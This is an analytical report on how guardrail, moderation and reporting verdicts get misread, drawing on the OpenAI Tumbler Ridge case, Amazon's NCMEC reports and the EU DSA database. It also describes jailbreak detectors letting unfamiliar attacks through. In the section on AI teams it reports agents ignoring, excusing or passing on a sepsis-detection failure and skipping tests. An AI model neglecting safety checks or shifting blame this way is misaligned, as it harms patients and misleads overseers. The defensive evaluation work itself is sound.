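On familiar prompts, the cascade did worse than either classifier alone. The drop in F1 from 0.968 to 0.911 implies about three times as many errors. The pattern filter probably caused most of the drop, because F1 was already down to 0.909 with only the filter followed by the word-frequency classifier. The filter decided 18% of the prompts, and the more accurate stages after it could not correct its mistakes.

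On unfamiliar prompts, the cascade missed 60% of the attacks, mostly because the second stage allowed them with high confidence instead of escalating them to the neural network. Majhi and colleagues report that 72% of the attacks bypassed escalation this way, but that figure seems to include every attack the first two stages would have missed on their own, even the 397 that the cascade escalated and caught. Running the neural network on every prompt would have caught nearly all the attacks, but it would also have wrongly flagged about two in five of the harmless prompts.

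The second stage's confident mistakes may partly come from a mismatch over what "allow" meant. Much of its training data consisted of elaborate jailbreak prompts, while the unfamiliar datasets, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, mostly contain plain harmful requests. Its "allow" may have meant that a prompt didn't resemble known jailbreaks, but the cascade treated it as "safe".

Majhi and colleagues found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of zero on all their jailbreak tests. They call this "a taxonomy mismatch, not a model failure", because none of its 14 categories covers attempts to override a model's instructions. In a majority vote, two such guards would outvote a good jailbreak detector, just as A and B outvoted C. But this explanation doesn't fit the unfamiliar set, because Llama Guard's categories do cover plain harmful requests, and Harsh and colleagues found that Llama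 Guard 4 caught over 90% of those in HarmBench. An error in how Majhi and colleagues ran the model could also explain a score of exactly zero.

A fixed margin also makes "escalated" mean different things for different harms. GuardChain sent 1.9% of familiar jailbreak prompts and 20.3% of unfamiliar ones to its last stage. When the researchers applied the same margin to toxic comments, GuardChain escalated 99.5% of them. The second stage's best cut-off for toxicity was 0.15, far below the 0.5 midpoint on which the margin is based. A high escalation rate could therefore indicate new attacks or just a badly placed margin.

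Cascades are still attractive because they save money. GuardChain cost about $3.58 per million requests on the unfamiliar prompts, compared with $6.80 for running the neural network on everything. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on these prompts from 0.478 to 0.573 and barely changed it on familiar ones. An operator could also send a random sample of confidently allowed prompts to the last stage, which would reveal mistakes that no margin can catch.

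### When software misreads a verdict

Product documentation describes several ways in which software can misinterpret a verdict and act on it as its maker did not intend. The makers either describe these hazards directly or describe features that lead to them. The documents report no incidents in which the hazards affected real users.

The clearest hazard is that software can mistake a warning for approval. Pydantic makes a toolkit for building agents in Python, and developers can write their own guards for it. According to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, a guard should return True to allow content, False to block it, or a special result object. If it returns anything else, the toolkit applies Python's usual test of whether a value counts as true. Any non-empty text passes that test, so a guard that returns the label "unsafe" lets the content through.

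The toolkit issues a warning when this happens, and a future release will raise an error instead. Until then, ordinary testing might miss the mistake. A guard that returns "safe" or "unsafe" would allow every message, so harmless test messages would get the expected result. Only a harmful one would show that the guard never blocks anything.

A developer could also make the opposite mistake without triggering the warning. OpenAI's `flagged` field is true for harmful content, but Pydantic treats True as permission. Code that returned `flagged` directly would allow harmful messages and block harmless ones. This error would be easier to notice because the application would refuse almost every request.

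The order of guards can matter even when each verdict is correct. Pydantic lets developers run several guards in a chain, and one guard can redact text, such as a password, before the next guard sees the message. The toolkit saves the redacted version only if the whole chain finishes. If a later guard blocks the message, the original stays in the conversation history with the password in it. The user sees a refusal, but the password could reach the model later if the application sends that history with another request. Pydantic suggests putting the redaction last when this matters, although the earlier guards then see the password.

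The same Pydantic verdict also has different consequences depending on what is being checked. A "block" on a user's message produces a polite refusal, while a "block" on the model's final output raises an error that the application must handle. A "retry" on that output asks the model to write it again. A "retry" on a tool's result runs the tool again after the first run has already taken effect, so a guard that returns "retry" because of the wording of a payment receipt could cause a second payment.

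Gateways can turn an advisory finding, such as OpenAI's `flagged`, into a refusal. agentgateway's *OpenAI moderation* describes a feature that calls OpenAI's moderation service and rejects any flagged request. It also describes a feature that has OpenAI attach moderation results to the model's reply, which the user still receives.

The documentation includes a test of both features with the message "I want to harm myself". The first returns the error "Content blocked by moderation policy". The second flags the message for self-harm, and the model replies that it is really sorry to hear the user is feeling this way. The finding may be identical in both cases, but a person in distress would experience the two responses very differently.

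The second feature has a setting called "Block" that doesn't stop flagged requests. When agentgateway tested it with four OpenAI models, each returned a full reply to a flagged request. This evidence comes from a test, not an incident, but it is stronger than a description of how software should behave. An operator who chose "Block" without testing it on a harmful message could believe that the system was stopping such requests.

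Another gateway, AISIX, rejects whatever OpenAI flags unless an operator has set a threshold for at least one category. In that case, according to *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, the gateway's documentation, AISIX enforces only the categories with thresholds. It blocks a message that reaches one of those thresholds even if OpenAI didn't flag it, and ignores OpenAI's flags in every other category.

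The example in AISIX's documentation sets thresholds only for violence and threatening harassment, so AISIX would ignore flags in OpenAI's other 11 categories, including sexual content involving minors. An operator who added a threshold to make the violence check stricter could switch off the other checks without realising it. The refusal message and the usage record don't name the category, so the operator would have to look in the gateway's log to find out which rule applied.

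AISIX also has separate settings for requests and replies that control what happens if the moderation check itself fails. XACML's deny-biased and permit-biased enforcers make the same choices about Indeterminate results. For security-critical policies, the AISIX documentation recommends blocking both requests and replies when the check fails.

### Parts that are safe alone

Testing each guard separately can miss problems that appear only when the parts run together, partly because a verdict can change what an agent does next. Ray ran an agent 949 times without a guard and 949 times with each of several guards that could block its actions. The strictest guard reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened on 78% of the agent's actions and reduced the share of tasks completed from 25% to 18%.

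A lighter guard intervened on 12% of actions. Across 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without this guard and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 22 as proof that blocking changes later behaviour, since an agent may try something else after a block. Some of them could instead be due to chance differences between runs. Either way, error rates measured on a fixed list of actions would not have predicted the result.

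Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that revise their own memory, prompts, skills and tools, and looked for failures caused by combining these updates. In their example, one update adds Bob to the list of people who can use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new account. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to an account nobody meant him to use.

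The researchers tested each pair of updates in four configurations: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the first three configurations were safe and each update alone left the agent able to do its task. They tested groups of three in the same way and required every smaller combination to be safe.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three |
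|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates vary too much between benchmarks to give a general estimate, and all the tests used one model. Zhang and colleagues did check the agents' actions in each case for evidence that the two updates had interacted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since three components with 10 versions each can be combined in 1,300 ways, counting both pairs and triples. The researchers instead built a monitor that checks only the combinations an agent is using. It reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% while checking between a fifth and a third of the agent's actions.

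Verdict words could plausibly fail in the same way, though the study doesn't test guardrails or the wording of their verdicts. Suppose a guard labels each message "safe" or "unsafe", and the system blocks everything not labeled "safe". One team adds a third label, "controversial", to the guard. This causes no harm alone, because the system still blocks anything not labeled "safe". Another team changes the system to block only messages labeled "unsafe". This also causes no harm alone, because the old guard has no third label. With both changes, every message labeled "controversial" gets through.

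## What goes wrong when a verdict is handed to people?

People who receive a verdict can misread its label, or understand it and still make a decision that others dispute. In 2025, journalists and politicians misread hundreds of thousands of child-protection reports from Amazon because one checkbox had several meanings. In June 2025, OpenAI reviewed a ChatGPT account that its software had flagged for violence, banned it and decided not to tell the police. Eight months later, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI misread a label, so the dispute over its decision is mainly about judgement. These cases show how a failure can happen, but they don't show how common failures are because most handovers never become public.

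### From flag to outside report

A case can change hands several times before it reaches the police. Each recipient gets a short label and may need information that the label omits.

| Who receives the case | What the label might be | What else they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer | "Flagged: violence", perhaps with a score | The text that triggered the flag, the conversation around it, the policy and the threshold |
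| Whoever decides on a ban | "Violation" | Which rule the user broke, and how sure the reviewer is |
| Whoever decides on a referral | "Banned" | Any sign of a target, a weapon or a date, and whether the user has other accounts |
| An outside body | "Reported" or "urgent" | How the company found the material, whether a person looked at it, and where the user is |

A reviewer might receive only one flagged message describing a school shooting, when earlier messages could show whether the user is writing a novel or has named a real school. Reviewers also can't correct mistakes they never see, such as the confident errors some models made in Safety-Flag.

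### The Tumbler Ridge account

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. According to her letter (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account, but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Employees had discussed whether to alert the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

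Because the ban and the referral had different thresholds, banning the user without a referral didn't mean that OpenAI expected an attack or considered the user harmless. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes software that scans for misuse, including use that may further violent activities, but the headline could lead a reader to take the flag as a warning of the shooting.

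The exact threshold for a referral is also unclear, because the published versions differ. O'Leary's letter refers to planning, while OpenAI's statement to 1130 NewsRadio, a Canadian station, refers to risk. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes a version with "or" in place of "and". The last two columns apply each wording to an invented case.

| Where the wording appeared | Wording | A detailed plan for an attack next year | A person close to violence, with no known plan |
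|---|---|---|---|
| O'Leary | "credible and imminent planning" | No referral | No referral |
| 1130 NewsRadio | "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" | No referral | Referral |
| The Standard | "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others" | Referral | No referral |

These may be loose descriptions of a single internal rule, but two reviewers who each worked from a different description would refer different people.

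OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that reviewers can refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the shooting. He also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today, although the company made that judgement knowing what the user later did.

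OpenAI's referral rule has undergone semantic drift, though its public wording has barely changed. *Our commitment to community safety* still describes the threshold for telling the police as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI used nearly the same phrase to explain why it had not referred the account, but now says the account would qualify. A police force that compared referrals from 2025 and 2026 could mistake looser criteria for a rise in dangerous users.

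OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, periodic reviews of its automated thresholds and better detection of banned users who return. It had learned that the shooter had used a second account only after the shooter's name became public. The evidence for these improvements comes mostly from OpenAI itself. British Columbia is suing the company and alleges that it never delivered the promised reforms, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

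Other lawsuits concern who made the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. According to Jung Ho-seon (정호선, 2026) in the column *AI & Law*, OpenAI admits that it banned the account and didn't notify the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not doing so. The plaintiffs still have to establish in court how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral, and whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

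### Should companies refer more cases?

Banning an account doesn't make its user less dangerous, and the company may no longer be able to see what they are planning. The police can sometimes combine a weak warning with information the company doesn't have, such as earlier threats. People don't necessarily tell a chatbot their target, weapon and date, so a rule that requires all three will miss some attackers. These are good reasons for a lower threshold for alerting the police than the one OpenAI says it used in June 2025.

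Privacy is the main argument on the other side. O'Leary notes that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, and most of them pose no threat. Some users write violent fiction, and others describe violent thoughts because they want help. Those who want help might stop asking for it if they expected a visit from the police.

Attacks are also rare, so a broader rule would mostly add referrals of people who would never attack anyone. OpenAI's letter doesn't give real numbers, so here is an invented example. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for violent content in a year, and five belong to future attackers. A strict rule refers 100 accounts to the police, including one of the five, while a broad rule refers 2,000, including four. The broad rule identifies three more attackers but also refers 1,897 more people who would not have attacked. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly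 on what the police do next, because checking existing records harms an innocent person much less than sending armed officers to their door.

Jung, a South Korean lawyer, points out that a company there could face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy dispute if it hands over a user's conversations. South Korean law doesn't specifically require private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime. Jung also says that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may, paradoxically, carry more responsibility than one that never looks. In the OpenAI lawsuits, the company's internal threshold won't decide the outcome, because a court can decide that the law required more.

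A broader rule would be easier to defend if each referral gave the police the reviewer's reasons, the relevant messages and a plain statement of what was missing, such as a named target. The police could then rank the cases. Without those details, more referrals could just shift the work of sorting cases from the company to the police.

### What the NCMEC fields mean

Companies have less discretion over child sexual abuse material. US law requires online platforms that become aware of it to report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the child-protection clearing house NCMEC. The reporting form has separate fields for facts that a single label would combine. The table uses the wording in Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software library generated from NCMEC's reporting format.

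| Field | What the company records | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed by company | Whether it has viewed the file | If blank, whether nobody looked or somebody looked and didn't record it |
| Generative AI | Whether it believes the file contains AI-generated content | How AI was involved, if the company uses the field more loosely |
| Potential meme | Whether someone shared the file as a joke or without apparent malice | If blank, whether anyone considered the question |
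| Escalate to high priority | A reason for urgency, such as immediate risk to a child | If blank, whether anyone assessed the risk |

The "viewed by company" field can determine whether the police need a warrant. According to the technology news site Techdirt, US law generally lets the government repeat a search that a private party has already made, but not go beyond it. If an employee opened a file before reporting it, the police can usually open it without one. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2021 appeals court ruling requires a warrant if nobody at the platform viewed the file. The same limits apply to NCMEC because another appeals court treated it as part of the government in 2016.

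Many companies find abuse material by hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A match may be strong evidence even if no employee has opened the file, so "not viewed" doesn't mean "probably harmless". But a file's not having been viewed can delay an investigation and prevent NCMEC from helping with the first review. Courts disagree on whether it is enough that someone viewed the matching image earlier.

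A blank field causes the same delay, even if an employee did look. *United States v. Weber* describes a 2020 report in which Instagram didn't indicate whether it had viewed two images. NCMEC hadn't viewed them, and a detective in Montana opened them without a warrant.

The escalation field records urgency, unlike the review priority in Google's tool, which measures confidence. But the field helps only if companies use it and include enough information to act on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies in 2025. NCMEC said the dating app Grindr often left out location information, even in reports Grindr considered high priority, and criticised Meta for failing to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts on 11 occasions. Meta (2026) has objected to NCMEC's description of its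 reporting in general.

NCMEC can't simply tell companies how to fill in the form. The Stanford researchers explain that if NCMEC told platforms what to look for or report, courts might treat the platforms as government agents and exclude the evidence they found. NCMEC was reluctant to write down best practices for this reason, so new staff at many platforms learned them from other companies. After Congress authorised guidance on related offences, NCMEC's *Guidelines on Identifiers of Online Enticement and Child Sex Trafficking* (2024) also defined the file labels. The "Generative AI" label is for content that the company believes someone created or altered with AI.

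### How Amazon's reports came to be misread

Companies used the "Generative AI" box for several other things. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* lists known abuse images found in training data, text prompts asking for abuse material, and attempts to upload known images as part of a prompt. A company could use a free-text field to explain which one it meant, but didn't have to.

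In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had submitted 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The newspaper's headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence of a rapid increase.

In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that Amazon's reports came from scans of data for training AI models, and Amazon said that none of them involved AI-generated material. Therefore, at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports from that half-year did not involve AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn had suspected for months that the number didn't mean 380,000 AI-generated images, but could not tell from the published figures what the reports were about.

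The January explanation was also misleading, because it described the reports as matches to known abuse images of real victims. Three months later, Amazon (2026) told the Senate that it had submitted 1,098,047 reports from these scans in 2025. After human review, it found that only 4,376 were abuse material and retracted the other 99.6% as false alarms. An Amazon spokesperson had already said that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

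Three separate problems caused this episode. The checkbox was unclear about how AI was involved, the scanner was wrong about most of the files, and the reports lacked details that police could use. A clearer checkbox would have prevented the headlines about AI-generated images, but it wouldn't have fixed the other two problems, and NCMEC would still have received over a million false alarms.

None of Amazon's reports gave police enough information to act on. Amazon told NCMEC that it had designed its systems not to collect information about the content or any associated user. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), the company said that its safeguards for training data could not provide the same detail as its consumer services. That is partly understandable, since a file collected from the public web may not be linked to any Amazon customer. But Amazon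 could have included the file's web address, and it later did so for confirmed material when the address was available.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the reports from 2025 that had some connection to generative AI.

| What the reports involved | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with nothing police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | Over 145,000 |
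| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded image and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, reported by other companies | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | About 3,000 |

The published groups don't account for about 70,000 of the more than 1.5 million reports. Even without Amazon, NCMEC received about 400,000 AI-related reports, roughly six times the total for 2024, so Amazon doesn't explain the whole increase. But these numbers don't measure how much AI-generated abuse material was circulating, because the groups cover different behaviour and NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was involved in 133,000 cases.

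According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon now has people check material from the public web before reporting it, and includes files and source addresses in its reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of redesigning its reporting system to allow more detail, but that the result would still depend on what companies chose to provide.

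### Who has to act on a flag?

A clear label doesn't help if every recipient expects someone else to act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem only in teams of AI agents. Applying the results to human reviewers is therefore an inference, although research on bystanders has found similar behaviour in people.

In one experiment, AI agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose how many missed cases to accept. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the software. They repeated most setups about 30 times with each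 of five Claude models.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. The Mythos teams were less likely to test the finished software and to discover that it missed sick patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents passed the problem to another agent, made excuses for it or ignored it.

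The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of each improvement came from more testing, discovery and attempts at repair.

| Set-up | Improvement in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by those behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
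| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system's safety, who could change any part of it. Other arrangements didn't reliably close the gap, including telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety and requiring coders to escalate concerns to the project manager. The escalation rule probably fell short partly because coders can only escalate problems they notice, and the teams often didn't run the tests that would have revealed them.

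The responsibility explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the agents' behaviour from transcripts and told it beforehand how well each run had turned out. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Naming a lead also worked less consistently in that task. Overall, combining a lead with a document was the most reliable option.

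The Amazon case looks more like this problem than the Tumbler Ridge case does. Amazon knew where its reports came from, and NCMEC knew that companies used the checkbox in different ways, yet the public misunderstanding lasted about six months. Amazon also helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. Someone responsible for explaining sudden changes in the figures might have caught the mistake sooner, but what the two organisations discussed privately is unknown.

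At OpenAI, by contrast, people reviewed the account and reached a decision. Naming a person to make that decision could make it easier to examine afterwards, but would not have settled how much evidence justified calling the police. Jung recommends that companies decide in advance who can refer a case and how to assess its specificity, target and timing, then keep an unalterable record of the reasons and approvals.

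## Have shared vocabularies worked where they have been tried?

Shared vocabularies have made labels easier to collect and audit, but organisations still use the same labels differently. Social media platforms in the European Union report their moderation decisions on a common form, yet they disagree about what counts as "automated". Anti-virus companies have had a common naming scheme since 1991 but still give the same file different names. On Bluesky, independent labellers publish their own definitions, which can differ for the same word.

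Organisations that use the same form, with the same lists of options, mean the same thing by their answers only if they would choose the same option for the same case. Software can check that an option is on the list, but not that it is the right one. In 2023, for example, Snapchat reported to the EU's transparency database that a few hundred of its moderation decisions followed notices from a "trusted flagger". In EU law, a trusted flagger is an organisation that the authorities have approved to report illegal content, and they hadn't approved any yet. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, suggest that Snapchat meant its own programme, which had the same name. The database accepted the reports because "trusted flagger" was a valid option.

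### The EU's common form

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons each time they restrict a user's content or account. The Commission has published these statements in its *DSA Transparency Database* since September 2023. In September 2026, the database's front page showed about 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months and 367 active platforms.

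The table shows four of the fields that the European Commission's *API and Schema* defines, and how eight large social media platforms used them in the database's first 100 days. Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 353 million statements that these platforms submitted in that time.

| Field | Options | How platforms differed |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Limits on visibility, payments, the service or the account, each with subtypes | For visibility, Facebook mostly chose "removed", Snapchat "disabled", and Pinterest and X "other" |
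| Legal ground | Illegal, or against the platform's terms | X always chose "illegal"; the others almost always chose their own terms |
| Category | One of 14 (now 16), plus optional keywords | Pinterest and X mostly chose pornography; Facebook, TikTok and YouTube mostly chose "scope of platform service" |
| Automation | Detection: yes or no. Decision: fully, partially or not automated | TikTok reported full automation for 92% of statements, Facebook for none |

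Some of these differences arise because the platforms host different content. But a platform could also file a nude image under either pornography or "scope of platform service", which included nudity. Optional keywords could have resolved this ambiguity, but half of the platforms never used them. YouTube added the keyword "other" to about 83% of its statements and used no other keyword.

The automation field shows most clearly that platforms can mean different things by the same option. In a separate transparency report for April to September 2023, Facebook reported automatically removing 46.7 million pieces of content, 94% of the total. Yet it marked none of its statements in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially automated" because its staff check the system's accuracy. If so, Facebook used "partially" for removals in which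 no person looked at the post, while TikTok would probably have called the same process "fully automated". Someone comparing the two platforms' statements would then wrongly conclude that Facebook relied much more on human judgement.

X reported using no automation, although it also reported acting on every item the day a user posted it. Its own transparency report, however, described automated tools and attributed 74% of its actions on accounts to them.

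Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million statements from a wider range of platforms, including shops and app stores, over ten days in November 2023. The platforms based 99.8% of these decisions on their own terms of service, so two statements in the same category can rest on different private rules. The word "illegal" was also unreliable, because the legal ground X gave most often was "NsfwAdultContent", which looks like an internal policy label rather than a law.

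Free-text explanations could have shown which rule a platform applied. The form requires one for every decision and allows up to 5,000 characters. But Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences between them, "This content was determined to violate terms of use" and the same sentence about an account. Google Shopping, which submitted over half of all the statements, used one standard text in 99.5% of them.

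### What the 2025 changes altered

On 1 July 2025, the Commission changed the database's categories to match a new template for platforms' transparency reports. It added four categories, dropped two, renamed two and changed many keywords.

| Type of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New description, same code | "Hate speech" | "Illegal incitement to violence and hatred based on protected characteristics" |
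| New name | "Scope of platform service" | "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" |
| Category dropped | "Pornography or sexualized content" | No direct replacement; optional keywords for adult sexual material and nudity remain |
| Keywords merged | Separate keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign information manipulation | One keyword for all three |

The hate speech keyword kept its code, but its meaning changed. Platforms could have used the old keyword when they removed hateful but lawful posts under their own rules, but the new description covers only illegal incitement. If hate speech reports fell after July 2025, the new wording could be the reason. The merged keyword also makes comparison harder, because old disinformation reports fit under it but new reports can't be separated into the old categories.

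The Commission handled the change better than Jigsaw handled its updates to Perspective. It published a table of old and new labels, dated the change, and kept older statements under the old definitions, so researchers can see where a trend might break, even if they can't correct for it.

A common template hasn't made the platforms' transparency reports agree with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first standardised reports, for the second half of 2025, with 630 million statements in the database. The table counts actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms. The numbers in each row should be about the same.

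| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

For actions that followed outside notices of illegal content, Snapchat's mismatch was the reverse, with 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. It may have counted ordinary user complaints as legal notices in the database but not in the report. Meta still marked no decisions in the database as fully automated, though it reported extensive automation elsewhere.

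The standard template also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for ads. If recall has its usual meaning here, its systems caught almost none of the violations in users' content and nearly all of those in ads. Such a large gap within one company suggests that YouTube calculated the two figures differently. The discrepancy doesn't show up in its accuracy figures, which were 98.9% and 97.7%.

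The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that people can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make in areas such as cyber violence. The mismatches make that claim too optimistic. The article also predicted, correctly, that matching categories would help people find inconsistencies between the two sources. The 2026 audit relied on the common format to find problems that would have been much harder to find in reports with different layouts.

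Trujillo and colleagues now recommend defining full and partial automation more clearly and checking platforms' reports automatically before publication. These checks would catch errors of form, such as TikTok's use of country codes for languages, but not Meta's use of "partially automated", because that is a permitted answer.

The EU's form has separate fields for the finding, the rule behind it, the action and the degree of automation, which guardrail makers could usefully copy. But it has no field for a classifier's score or threshold, and it covers only content that a platform restricted, so it can't show what the platform missed. The law also required platforms to fill it in, so a voluntary scheme for guardrails would probably get less complete answers.

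### Many names for one virus

Vesselin Bontchev, an anti-virus researcher, describes a user whose scanners reported the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. The user thought the computer had five viruses. When removing one made the other scanners stop reporting theirs, the user concluded that the remaining four had noticed and were hiding.

A group of researchers called CARO created a malware naming scheme in 1991 to prevent this kind of confusion. It builds each name from parts such as the platform, the family and the variant. Bontchev calls it the most widely used scheme in anti-virus products, although no product follows it completely.

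Two scanners could both follow the naming scheme perfectly and still call the same virus by different names, such as "Win32/MyDoom.BQ" and "Win32/MyDoom.ED", because both names are valid. To settle which name was right, the industry would have needed a reference collection of all known malware and a team of independent experts to maintain it. Nearly all the qualified people already worked for anti-virus companies, and over 5,000 new malicious programs often appeared in a month. CARO also had no power to make companies follow the scheme.

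MITRE, a US non-profit, took a different approach with Common Malware Enumeration. MITRE's *CME Identifiers* describes giving each threat a short number, published with a description and a list of the names that different companies used. Companies could keep their own names and add the number. This was closer to sharing a meaning than CARO's scheme, because each number referred to one particular threat.

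The project didn't last. MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME)* explains that malware shifted in late 2006 from worldwide outbreaks to more targeted attacks, which reduced the public's need for common names. eWeek's *CME RIP* contrasts the project with CVE, MITRE's list of software vulnerabilities, whose numbers appear in almost every disclosure of a security flaw. Volume is one likely reason for the difference. CME started with 999 numbers, which would have lasted less than a week at 5,000 new programs a month, so it could cover only the most prominent threats.

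Antivirus companies also had little commercial reason to agree on names. *An Analysis of Android Malware* found generic and inconsistent labels even among leading products, and its researchers infer that the makers concentrate on detecting malware rather than classifying it. Customers mostly need a scanner to stop the file, whatever name it uses. The same may be true of guardrail customers.

### Reconciling the names afterwards

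Since companies didn't agree on names in advance, researchers built tools to reconcile them. These tools usually start with VirusTotal, a Google service that checks an uploaded file with about 70 anti-virus engines and returns every result.

*MalDICT* (2023) gives an example of nine labels for one file. Six correctly identify its family, Andromeda, but use four different names: Andromeda twice, Gamarue twice, Androm once and Wauchos once. A simple count of the names ends in a tie between Andromeda and Gamarue. If a tool first merges the four aliases, Andromeda has six labels and Zeus, the wrong family, has one.

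The best-known tool, AVclass, filters a file's labels and returns the most common family name. *Using Static and Dynamic Malware features to perform Malware Ascription* (2021) describes this as plurality voting, meaning that the most common name is chosen even without a majority. If no family name remains after filtering, AVclass returns "SINGLETON". Its successor, introduced in *AVClass2* (2020), returns several tags instead of one name, so it can also describe what the malware does.

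Tools that reconcile malware names still leave some samples unlabeled. According to *AVMiner* (2022), AVclass failed to label about 40% of a set of malware samples from 2020, and AVclass2 failed to label about 20%. The paper promotes a competing tool, so these results may not be typical.

The names also don't match those from other methods. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) compares AVclass with YARA rules, which identify malware by patterns that analysts write. Across 1,196 malicious programs, each YARA family corresponded to an average of 4.2 AVclass names, while each AVclass name corresponded to an average of 1.5 YARA families. Some of the AVclass names may be subfamilies, in which case both methods could be right and differ only in how finely they divide malware.

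This approach would be harder to apply to guardrails. Malware researchers can look for aliases by checking which names often appear on the same files. But harm labels that often appear together can still refer to different harms, as with hate speech and discrimination, which GuardZoo merged. Voting also needs many verdicts on the same item, and few companies would pay to run dozens of guards on every message.

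### Changing verdicts and copied labels

Anti-virus engines also change their verdicts on whether a file is malicious at all. Zhu, Shi and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year, starting in August 2018, and tracked the verdicts of 65 engines (*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*). On the first day, about half of the files were flagged by at least one engine.

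More than half of the verdict changes were reversed the next day. After day 50, only about 9% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine until the end of the study. Engine updates caused most of the changes, but in 15% of cases an engine gave a different verdict even though its version and update date were the same. Recording a guard's version is therefore necessary for interpreting an old verdict, but it may not be enough to reproduce the verdict.

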